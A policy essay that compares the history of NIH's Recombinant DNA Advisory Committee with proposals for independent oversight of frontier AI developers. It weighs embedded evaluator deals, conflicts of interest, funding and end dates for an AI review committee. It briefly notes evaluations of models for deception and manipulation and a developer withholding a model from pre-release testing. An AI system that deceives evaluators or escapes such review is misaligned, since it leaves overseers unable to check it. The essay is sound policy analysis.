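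By the 1980s, people who worked at universities could also have commercial interests. Stanford and the University of California held the patent on one of the main techniques for combining DNA. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, and Congress made it easier for universities to patent discoveries from federally funded research. Wright's *Molecular Politics* dates genetic engineering's arrival in business to 1976–79 and a "cloning gold rush" to 1979–82. NIH relaxed the Guidelines in steps between December 1978 and April 1982, almost exactly the period of the gold rush.

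The match in timing between commercial interest and the relaxed rules is suggestive but not conclusive, because the reassuring laboratory results arrived in the same years. Walters adds that other industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules at about the same time, though biologists and companies there had similar hopes of profit. Commercial interest also predated the relaxation. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early cloning experiment both helped prompt the call for a pause and encouraged entrepreneurs, which makes it harder to argue that caution declined once commercial interest arrived.

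The best evidence for capture by the field is the decisions that had the least support, including the exemptions for yeast and *Bacillus subtilis* and the end of central monitoring. Both changes saved scientists trouble without a matching gain in knowledge, though overconfidence could have produced the same decisions.

### Votes against the field

The committee would probably have dissolved itself in 1981 if it had simply served leading biologists. By then, some of the Asilomar organisers, who had asked for the committee, wanted to abolish it and the NIH office that supported it, and to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code. Fredrickson and Thornton, the committee's lay chairman, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, and its members rejected the voluntary code. Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organiser, had complained by early 1979 that the committee was beginning to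 resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

A critic could reply that a mild committee served the field better than none. Fredrickson and Thornton wanted it to keep advising scientists, but also to reassure the public and policymakers, which would help prevent legislation. That motive was stronger in 1977, when a dozen bills were pending, than in 1981, when Congress had mostly lost interest. It also doesn't explain why a majority of those voting in 1979 wanted to make the rules compulsory for companies, which a captured committee would not have asked for.

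Members also disagreed about particular proposals. They split over Rosenberg's first plan and the liver cancer trial, and they deferred the Black and Fakhrai proposal. Outright refusals seem to have been rarer than deferrals, which let researchers try again with better evidence. But a low number of refusals would prove little about the committee's independence, because researchers don't usually submit proposals that the rules clearly exclude. For example, the committee had no need to vote down germline trials after it announced that it wouldn't consider them.

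The published votes are least useful on recusal because they give only the number of abstentions, not whether members abstained because of a conflict of interest or because they were undecided. An AI committee could easily fix this by publishing each member's interests and the reason for each abstention.

### The monitoring board proposal of 2000

In March 2000, about six months after a patient died in a gene therapy trial, one of the committee's own working groups proposed a national data and safety monitoring board to review harmful events across the field. Such a board is a group of experts who examine results while a trial is still running and can recommend stopping it. BioCentury's *RAC skeptical of safety board proposal* (2000) reports that many members objected to how much data researchers would have to submit and how quickly. Under the plan, researchers would have had to immediately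 send the committee some data that they sent the FDA once a year. Several members also said they trusted the FDA to interpret reports of harm and act on them.

The members' confidence in the FDA was partly reasonable, because the FDA, unlike the committee, could stop a trial, and two sets of reports might have created confusion about who was responsible. If the members had mainly wanted to protect researchers, they would have had little reason to praise an agency that could stop the researchers' trials.

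The objection to timing looks more like deference to the field. Faster reports would have burdened researchers, but a board that might need to stop a trial within a week has little use for an annual report. Confidence in the FDA also didn't answer the case for a national board, which could have compared events across trials and discussed them in public. The failings after the patient's death included the way the FDA shared information with NIH, which was a reason not to rely on the FDA alone.

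The episode probably involved some of both. It would be stronger evidence of capture if the loudest objectors turned out to be running gene therapy trials themselves. The working group also deserves some credit, since the plan came from inside the committee.

### Evidence that only developers hold

Biologists outside a laboratory could usually repeat what its staff had done. A rival with the right safety cabinets could test whether weakened *E. coli* was harmless, for example. Outsiders can rarely do this with a frontier model, because the developer controls the model and most of the computing power, and employs many of the people who understand it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often receive limited access to models, limited information and little time.

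For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, before releasing it. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for biological or cyber attacks. It did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review its methods. It said the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". The review was useful, since it led OpenAI to change its procedure, but the reviewers couldn't run the experiment they were judging.

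An AI committee would therefore face a harder version of NIH's problem. A committee of outsiders would depend on developers for evidence, and one with many former developers would raise the same doubts about its judgement as the 1976 membership did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the developers offered a partial answer. Dario Amodei promised on September 12 that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes Amodei's view that the evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI's promise of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately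 describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Both companies have since reached agreements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

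The table compares three of these arrangements. Most of its details on Apollo's terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi. The entry on Apollo's pay gives OpenAI's general policy from 2025, and the terms for this project may differ.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Nonprofits would use their own funds | Anthropic | OpenAI offers to pay all outside assessors, and some decline |
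| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Less than METR, with details still developing | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What may it publish? | Its findings, with no company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Less than METR, with details still developing | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

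The companies' power to choose their assessors is the biggest weakness. Researchers whose work the NIH committee reviewed didn't pick its members, and in 1978 the health secretary named the new ones. OpenAI chooses the organisations that assess it, and in many cases it also approves each member of the team and selects the staff they can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but other critics make similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that they can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships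 over time.

Restrictions on conversations with staff matter because staff often know where evaluators should look. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Employees may still be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

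The projects are also short and narrow. Apollo's team of six has four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what people would most expect an auditor to do.

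Who pays matters less for METR than for most evaluators, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and can probably afford to lose a client. Accenture, by contrast, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic itself wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that standard.

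METR's record is the best evidence that a chosen evaluator can still be critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and objected, among other things, to the small sample in a survey of how staff used the model. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. But METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that relying on strong working relationships with companies affected how it worked. For example, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. This is close to what Park and Thacher worried about, since a company's preferences could have an effect without anyone at METR being dishonest.

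### The gain-of-function comparison

Some people expect AI oversight to repeat the failures of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joe Borelli, a consultant and former New York City councilman, argues that enthusiastic experts led the government to fund this work without adequate safeguards, and that NIH misjudged the costs and benefits. He thinks AI developers are pushing ahead with the same enthusiasm, and wants the government to require reports of AI incidents and extend its oversight to systems companies use only internally.

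Borelli makes a fair point about incentives. NIH funded the research and helped judge its risks, as it had with recombinant DNA, and an AI developer that selects its own evaluators has a similar conflict of interest. But Borelli doesn't examine how the reviews worked, so he can't show whether they failed because of capture, poor information or weak rules. He also writes as if the research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, a claim many virologists dispute. The case for independent AI review is stronger without it. His proposals would still help, because a legal duty to report incidents would let reviewers learn that something went wrong without relying on a company's goodwill.

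### Safeguards and their price

Independent funding would stop a developer from paying its own examiner. Congress could charge large developers a fee and give the money to the committee, which would then hire evaluators and assign them to companies. The industry as a whole would still pay, but no evaluator would lose income by displeasing one firm. However, evaluators might lose the free use of models that companies now offer, and they would have to compete for staff with some of the richest employers in the world. Even with enough money, they would need time on the developer's own computers to repeat an experiment like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.

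Assigning evaluators would also require a legal right of entry. No developer funds or appoints the UK's AI Security Institute, but it still needs permission to test a model. Citing people who spoke to the Financial Times, Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Bank examiners are independent mostly because the bank doesn't choose them and can't send them away.

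A cooling-off period would make people wait, perhaps for a year or two, before moving between a developer and the body that reviews it. OpenAI's programme includes rules on cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. The wait is a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast, because someone who left a laboratory two years ago may never have worked with anything like its current models. A committee could still draw on recent experience by applying the wait only to voting members. Recent employees who disclosed their interests could testify, explain technical points and help write tests, but not vote on a former employer's model.

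Developers have discussed a different restriction, which would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but do little for independence, and might even reduce it, because an evaluator with a single client has more to lose by offending that client. It would also prevent evaluators from noticing that two companies had the same problem. Separate teams within one organisation, like those METR uses to protect Anthropic's information, have fewer drawbacks.

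An AI review committee should not sit in an agency whose job is to promote AI. That counts against the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, even though Anthropic's draft bill would have it register evaluators. Walters' idea of an independent agency fits better. But NIH had advantages that a new agency would lack. Its director understood the research well enough to brief the members himself, its staff knew the scientists, and it controlled their grants. A new agency would need its own technical staff and legal powers, and until it had them it might depend on AI developers more than NIH ever depended on the scientists it funded.

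The host should also not be able to close the committee just because it has become inconvenient. Members of NExTRAC, the old committee's successor, spent two years on a plan to involve communities more in NIH-funded research. According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya praised the plan at the meeting where they presented it, and the members learned that the meeting would be their last. A law that gave an AI committee a fixed term and its own budget would make it harder to close, even if it were captured.

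## Whether a committee is needed once a regulator exists

A committee that is hard to close may outlive its usefulness, as NIH thought the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had by 2019. Anyone running a gene transfer trial by then had to satisfy the FDA, a hospital ethics board and a local biosafety committee. People who agreed with NIH saw the national committee as a temporary way to oversee an alarming new technology until bodies with legal powers were ready to take over. Others thought it did work that no regulator does, especially discussing individual experiments in public, and expected that work to stop.

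The committee lost a large part of its job twice, first to several agencies in the 1980s and then to the FDA from the 1990s. The theory that such a committee serves as a bridge until regulators take over fits the first handover much better than the second.

### Environmental releases

NIH reviewed the release of engineered organisms for only a few years, and its legal position was weak throughout. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), Rifkin's organisation challenged NIH's approval of Steven Lindow's test of frost-protecting bacteria. A federal appeals court upheld an order stopping the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The court lifted a wider ban on approving other releases, so NIH could have continued to approve them if it had done the assessments.

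In June 1986 the White House published a framework that divided biotechnology among agencies according to the laws they already enforced. The Environmental Protection Agency became responsible for microbes used as pesticides, the Department of Agriculture for most engineered crops, and the FDA kept food and drugs. The committee had done some of the groundwork, since other agencies had already adopted the NIH Guidelines.

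The new arrangement had an advantage because these agencies could impose binding rules on companies that took no NIH money. Even Hammond, who regrets the committee's end, wants an independent agency and compulsory rules to back any successor.

### Gene transfer passes to the FDA

The FDA had legal power over gene transfer trials from the start, so researchers needed its permission as well as NIH's. By the mid-1990s, many of them thought one permission was enough. Brown reports that the committee, under pressure from researchers who wanted faster decisions, chose to stop reviewing every trial and look only at unfamiliar ones, such as gene therapy before birth or trials that used a new vector (the virus or other carrier that takes a gene into the patient's cells). Varmus, the NIH director, had asked a panel led by the geneticist Inder Verma to assess the committee, and the panel endorsed the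 lighter workload. Barrie Carter, who ran research at a gene therapy company, welcomed the end of "silly case-by-case review".

In 1995, NIH and the FDA agreed to choose jointly which trials needed public discussion. In 1996, NIH director Harold Varmus proposed abolishing the committee but settled for a smaller one. NIH gave up its power to approve trials in 1997, which left the FDA as the only federal agency that could stop one. The committee could still discuss unusual trials in public, and researchers still had to send NIH their plans and report serious harm to patients. But without the power to withhold approval, NIH had fewer ways to enforce these requirements.

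### Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers had given him a gene carried by a modified adenovirus, a common type of virus. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects* says the treatment, not his underlying illness, seemed to have killed him.

Reporters then discovered that researchers had been keeping other deaths from NIH. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) counted at least six. One researcher had reported a death but asked NIH officials and committee members to keep it confidential. NIH demanded the missing reports, which brought the total to 691 serious adverse events (deaths and serious illnesses), according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. Researchers had reported only 39 of these on time, and NIH had never seen the other 652. Distillations dates the events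 to the seven years before Gelsinger's death.

These figures are evidence of poor reporting but weak evidence of how dangerous gene therapy was, because many volunteers were already very ill and many of the late reports did not explain the cause of death. The figures also cover only reports that NIH had not received, some of which may have reached the FDA.

Critics of NIH blamed its oversight. *Gene Therapy*, a web page from Rep. Waxman's office, made this criticism in its heading, and its argument, based on a 6% reporting rate, is hard to dispute. The FDA, by contrast, suspended all human research at the Pennsylvania institute in January 2000, about four months after the death. The university later paid the government $514,000 to settle. The case strongly supports the view that advice is no substitute for legal power.

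The committee's defenders could reply that secrecy was the larger problem. In a notice proposing stricter rules, NIH complained that some investigators and companies had begun to mark their trial plans or reports of harm as confidential. The committee worked in public, so it could not review confidential material. Under the proposed rules, researchers would report every harmful event immediately and NIH staff would pass the reports to the committee. The FDA also quickly revised its policy on sharing information.

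Researchers were probably already ignoring the reporting rule before the 1997 reforms, when the committee was at its strongest. The figures cover a period that began around 1992, when researchers still needed NIH's approval, so the reforms could explain the unreported events only if nearly all of them happened in the last two years of that period.

NIH responded by strengthening the committee. *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (Gostin, Altevogt and Pope, 2014) reports that by 2014 the committee had a Gene Transfer Safety Assessment Board, which collected and compared reports of harm across all the trials. That work is different from approving a trial, and it would have been useful before 1999. A regulator that examines one application at a time could also do it, but the companies that own the data would prefer it to do so privately.

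### The Institute of Medicine's test

Around 2012, NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the advisory committee still needed to review trials. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer, chaired the inquiry. By then the advisory committee was choosing about 20% of proposed trials for public discussion. Gostin and colleagues explain that its advice had no legal force, but in practice researchers could not go ahead without it. The old fears had mostly faded, but review still caused delays and paperwork.

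In Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), the panel recommended reviewing a trial only if it passed two tests. The FDA and the local boards had to be unable to review it adequately, and at least one of these had to apply:

- It used a vector, genetic material or delivery method that nobody had tried in people.
- Its evidence of safety came from a new kind of laboratory or animal model whose value nobody had confirmed.
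- It might have toxic effects that were not widely known, which would make it hard for other reviewers to judge.

The NIH director could also select a trial for review if it raised serious social or ethical concerns. But the Institute wanted a strict reading of novelty, under which trying a familiar technique on a new disease, on vulnerable patients or to enhance healthy people would not count as novel.

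The Institute tried out its criteria on real trials that the committee had recently chosen:

| Trial | Why the committee chose it | Result under the new criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A virus that can still multiply, injected into the veins of people with brain tumours | Earlier trials had found traces of the virus in patients' blood, and one patient had a severe reaction | Possible review, because of the third criterion |
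| A gene injected around the spinal cord of children with a fatal nerve disease | New gene, new route and a new disease, in children | Review, because nobody had tried that gene or route |
| A gene to cut off the blood supply of head and neck cancers | First use in the United States, plus questions about the trial's design | No review |

The third trial shows what the Institute considered wasteful. The committee wanted to discuss the choice of chemotherapy and whether the analysis should consider each tumour's location. These were sensible questions, but the FDA and the ethics boards could ask them too.

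The Institute also wanted the NIH director to select the trials, because it thought the committee had become "self-perpetuating" by choosing its own work. The worry was reasonable, since a body that sets its own agenda can usually find more to discuss. But the proposal gave control to an agency that had already tried to abolish the committee.

### From three reviews to none

NIH adopted most of this in 2016. According to its *RAC Revisions Factsheet* (2016), a researcher registering a trial would have to include written opinions from the local boards on whether the committee should see it. In June, two months after the rules took effect, the committee publicly reviewed the first proposed trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* (Mezher, 2018) reports that the committee reviewed only three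 of the 275 trials submitted in a little over two years. At the earlier rate of 20%, it would have reviewed about 55.

In August 2018 Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA, proposed ending the reviews entirely. The FDA had approved its first three gene therapies the year before, and The Hospitalist reports that the agency had more than 700 active applications to test others. Collins and Gottlieb no longer saw evidence that gene therapy's risks were unique or unpredictable enough to need special oversight. Gene therapy researchers were sending the same plans, annual reports and reports of harm to both agencies, which happened in no other field of medicine.

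Sending much the same papers to both the FDA and NIH once made sense because the agencies used them for different purposes. The FDA could regulate companies while keeping their information confidential, and NIH could make the research visible to the public. Dropping the NIH submissions would save work, but the public could no longer follow the trials unless the FDA made its files public.

*Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (Adelman, Albritton et al., 2018), by nineteen scientists and ethicists, objected to the proposal. They argued that it was unfair to cite the small number of reviews as a reason for ending them, because NIH itself had been setting the committee's agenda. They also rejected ClinicalTrials.gov, the public register of trials, as a substitute because it doesn't cover laboratory research, nobody checks the science of the trials it lists, and researchers rarely post their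 results although the rules require it.

Their first point seems only partly right to me, because the low number, three, fits two explanations. The local boards may have learned to handle almost everything, as the Institute hoped, or they may have had little reason to ask for an extra review that would delay their own colleagues. NIH doesn't appear to have checked a sample of the other 272 to find out which.

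PRIM&R, an organisation for people who work in research ethics, agreed that NIH should remove requirements that did not benefit patients. But it wanted to keep the public review of individual trials, because that was where people could ask whether some research, such as editing genes that children would inherit, should start at all. The FDA asks the narrower question of whether a product is safe and effective.

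Two people connected with the Pennsylvania trial disagreed about whether the RAC was still needed. James Wilson, who had run the institute where Gelsinger died, wrote an editorial called "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done", according to Medical Xpress' *Is the end of the recombinant DNA Advisory Committee a good thing?* (2018). He praised the committee's contribution but thought it now duplicated the FDA's work. Gelsinger's father asked NIH to keep the reviews.

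NIH received 43 comments on its plan, few of which supported or opposed all of it (NIH, 2019). Some people said local boards lacked the expertise to judge unusual trials and should be able to refer them upwards, particularly those involving children. NIH answered that local boards had always been responsible for biosafety and could bring in outside experts. It went ahead in April, removing the committee from the rules on laboratory work as well as gene transfer.

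| What the committee did | Who has done it since 2019 |
|---|---|
| Judged whether a trial was safe enough | The FDA and hospital ethics boards |
| Judged the risk of infection to staff and others | Local biosafety committees |
| Discussed individual trials in public | Nobody, at national level |
| Compared harm across trials and published the data | The FDA still receives reports, but NIH stopped updating its public database |
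| Advised local boards on difficult cases | NIH staff |
| Voted in public on changes to the Guidelines | NIH decides after inviting comments, and consults advisers "as needed" |

The first two rows support those who saw the committee as a bridge. The Institute of Medicine had most wanted to preserve the next two, and NIH had no real replacement for them. The Institute had recommended that NIH keep registering every trial and pooling the reports of harm. NIH dropped both because researchers were already sending the same plans and reports to the FDA.

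Kahn and Mastroianni, who had served on the committee in the early 2000s, wrote in *Sunset on the RAC* that its success might well be a reason to end it. But they noted that nobody had defined success in advance or said how to decide that the committee had achieved it. They warned that without such criteria, people would be reluctant to set up special oversight for the next technology because they would expect the oversight to be permanent.

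### NExTRAC

NIH promised that the renamed committee, NExTRAC, would preserve a public forum. Its members considered gene editing, devices that act on the brain, synthetic biology and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. A gene drive could reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes, but the ecological effects are uncertain. The committee's report on gene drives led NIH to revise the Guidelines in 2024, so it was of some use.

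The committee that succeeded the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met only about twice a year and had a much wider subject. A legal scholar named Cargill complained that it never took up xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in people, although its members had raised the topic at their first meeting. In *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, Finch and Gostin discuss this complaint and partly excuse the committee, on the grounds that it lacked the resources for all the technologies that met its own criteria for discussion. A committee that reviews applications has to deal with whatever arrives, whereas one that chooses its topics can leave out an important one without explaining why.

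In 2018 some people warned NIH that removing the committee's duties from the Guidelines would leave it less protected, because its charter would be easier to change. NIH replied that charters were the normal place to set out a committee's duties. In May 2025 NIH told NExTRAC's members that it was closing the panel as part of the government's drive for efficiency, and the panel last met on September 29. The NIH director said public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues" but did not make clear what they were.

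Gostin led the inquiry that recommended limiting the old committee. He and Finch now want either a reformed NExTRAC or another body with scientists, ethicists and lay members, properly funded and meeting regularly. This is consistent with his earlier position, since he thought most of the individual reviews were redundant but still saw a need for the public forum.

### The German commission

West Germany kept its expert committee when it passed a law. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, describes public arguments there in the 1980s that were much more intense than those in the United States, Britain or France. People often discussed recombinant DNA together with cloning, embryo research and in vitro fertilisation, and some saw all of these against the background of Nazi eugenics. Many molecular biologists complained that the public had confused separate subjects.

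The German government set up a central commission for biological safety in 1978 to advise on experiments. The Genetic Engineering Act of 1990 gave state authorities legal control over laboratories and required a federal authority's approval for releases of genetically modified organisms, but it also made the commission a permanent scientific adviser to both. An authority that departs from the commission's opinion on a licence has to explain why in writing.

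The commission probably survived because the authorities needed it. Individual states controlled laboratories, and few could have employed their own specialists in every kind of engineered organism. The FDA had its own scientists and so had less use for NIH's committee. The German example shows that an advisory body can work alongside a regulator, but it's weaker evidence that every regulator needs one. It also doesn't settle the argument about openness, because a body can advise officials well without letting the public see much of its work.

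### An end date for an AI committee

An AI committee's end could be planned from the start, so that nobody has to invent reasons for closing it later. The simplest way is to set a fixed date, so Congress might create the committee for five years and let it lapse unless Congress voted to renew it. But a developer could refuse to cooperate and wait for the committee to expire, and Congress might be too divided to renew it.

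Conditions would be a better basis than a fixed date for deciding when an AI review committee is no longer needed. Kahn and Mastroianni list the features that made gene transfer special in its early years, and most of them can be turned into questions about AI. The signs and answers below are estimates and do not come from their article.

| Reason for special review | Sign that it has passed | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
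|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New models raise only dangers that reviewers have handled before | No. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at its highest risk level for cyberattacks |
| Uncertainty | Tests done before release predict what happens afterwards | No. METR's tasks can't reliably measure the best models |
| Danger to outsiders | Failures harm only people who accepted the risk | No. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test |
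| Few qualified reviewers | A public body can check a developer's evidence itself | Partly. Testing institutes have the skills but often need permission |

By this measure an AI committee would not end soon, but it could hand over particular jobs as other bodies became able to do them, much as oversight of environmental releases went to agencies with the right powers. New York's new office will receive incident reports from January 2027, so a federal committee might not need to collect them too. But the office won't approve models before release, and no federal body has general power to do so. A temporary committee would be needed for less time in the European Union, where the Commission can already restrict a model.

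The handover should also cover the public part of each job. If NIH had been required to find someone to run its database and hold open discussions before closing the committee, it might have had to continue both or admit that it was ending them.

### A committee for novel cases

The Institute of Medicine's criteria would adapt fairly easily to AI. A committee could review a model if it had a dangerous ability that no released model had, if the case for its safety relied on an unproven test, or if a few developers or evaluators knew of a problem that others didn't. Astra would have qualified on the first ground, but a small update that fixed a fault in an existing model would not qualify.

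Limiting review to novel cases would probably exclude fewer cases in AI than it did in medicine. A virus that doctors have used safely in hundreds of patients becomes routine, while each new generation of models may have abilities that nobody has reviewed. The committee might therefore review most of the leading developers' major releases, which is still a manageable number because there are so few of these companies.

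The Institute's other condition, that no existing body could review the case adequately, would matter more. American law has so few binding checks on AI that almost every important case would meet this condition in 2027. If Congress later gave an agency the power to test models, fewer cases would qualify, and the committee would have less work without anyone having to abolish it.

Copying the strict definition of novelty would be a mistake, though. The Institute could leave out new uses and vulnerable patients because the FDA and ethics boards already covered them. If a company put an ordinary AI model into a toy that small children become attached to, there might be no equivalent body to notice.

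Whoever chose the cases would have a lot of power over the committee. The 2016 rules relied on local boards and NIH to call for reviews, and hardly any followed. An AI committee should be able to take up a case by a vote of, say, a third of its members, with a yearly limit to address the Institute's worry that the committee would keep creating work for itself. Testing institutes could also refer cases. The UK's AI Security Institute got worrying results when it tested Astra before release, and could have sent them to a committee then. But referrals based on such tests would miss models that a developer declined to submit, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1.

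### A permanent seat inside a regulator

The third possibility is the German model, in which a law creates a regulator with the power to decide and a committee with a permanent right to advise it. The committee would have no end date, and its members could see confidential evidence under the regulator's rules. The EU's scientific panel is already similar, but it has no general duty to meet in public, so it would not replace the public deliberation that NIH's committee did best.

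The regulator could also ignore the advice, as the FDA did over Aduhelm. Germany requires a regulator that does this to give written reasons, which is a modest remedy, and Walters and his colleagues suggested a similar requirement for genome editing. But the public would gain little from reasons that only officials can read.

In the United States, the difficulty is where to put the committee. The bill by Gottheimer and Lawler would have the National Security Agency test new models, but a spy agency is poorly suited to holding open meetings. A committee there might end up like an American biosecurity group that Hammond describes. The government set up that group to review work that could make pandemic viruses more dangerous, and it didn't publish even its members' names. A committee inside the NSA could improve the agency's judgement under similar secrecy, but outsiders would have to trust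 that it existed.

It would be better to separate secret testing from public debate. The agency could test a model and send an unclassified summary to a committee outside the agency, which would question the developer in public before the agency's 30 days ran out. Congress would need to write the committee's duties, budget and right to those summaries into law, since NExTRAC had only a charter and lasted less than six years.
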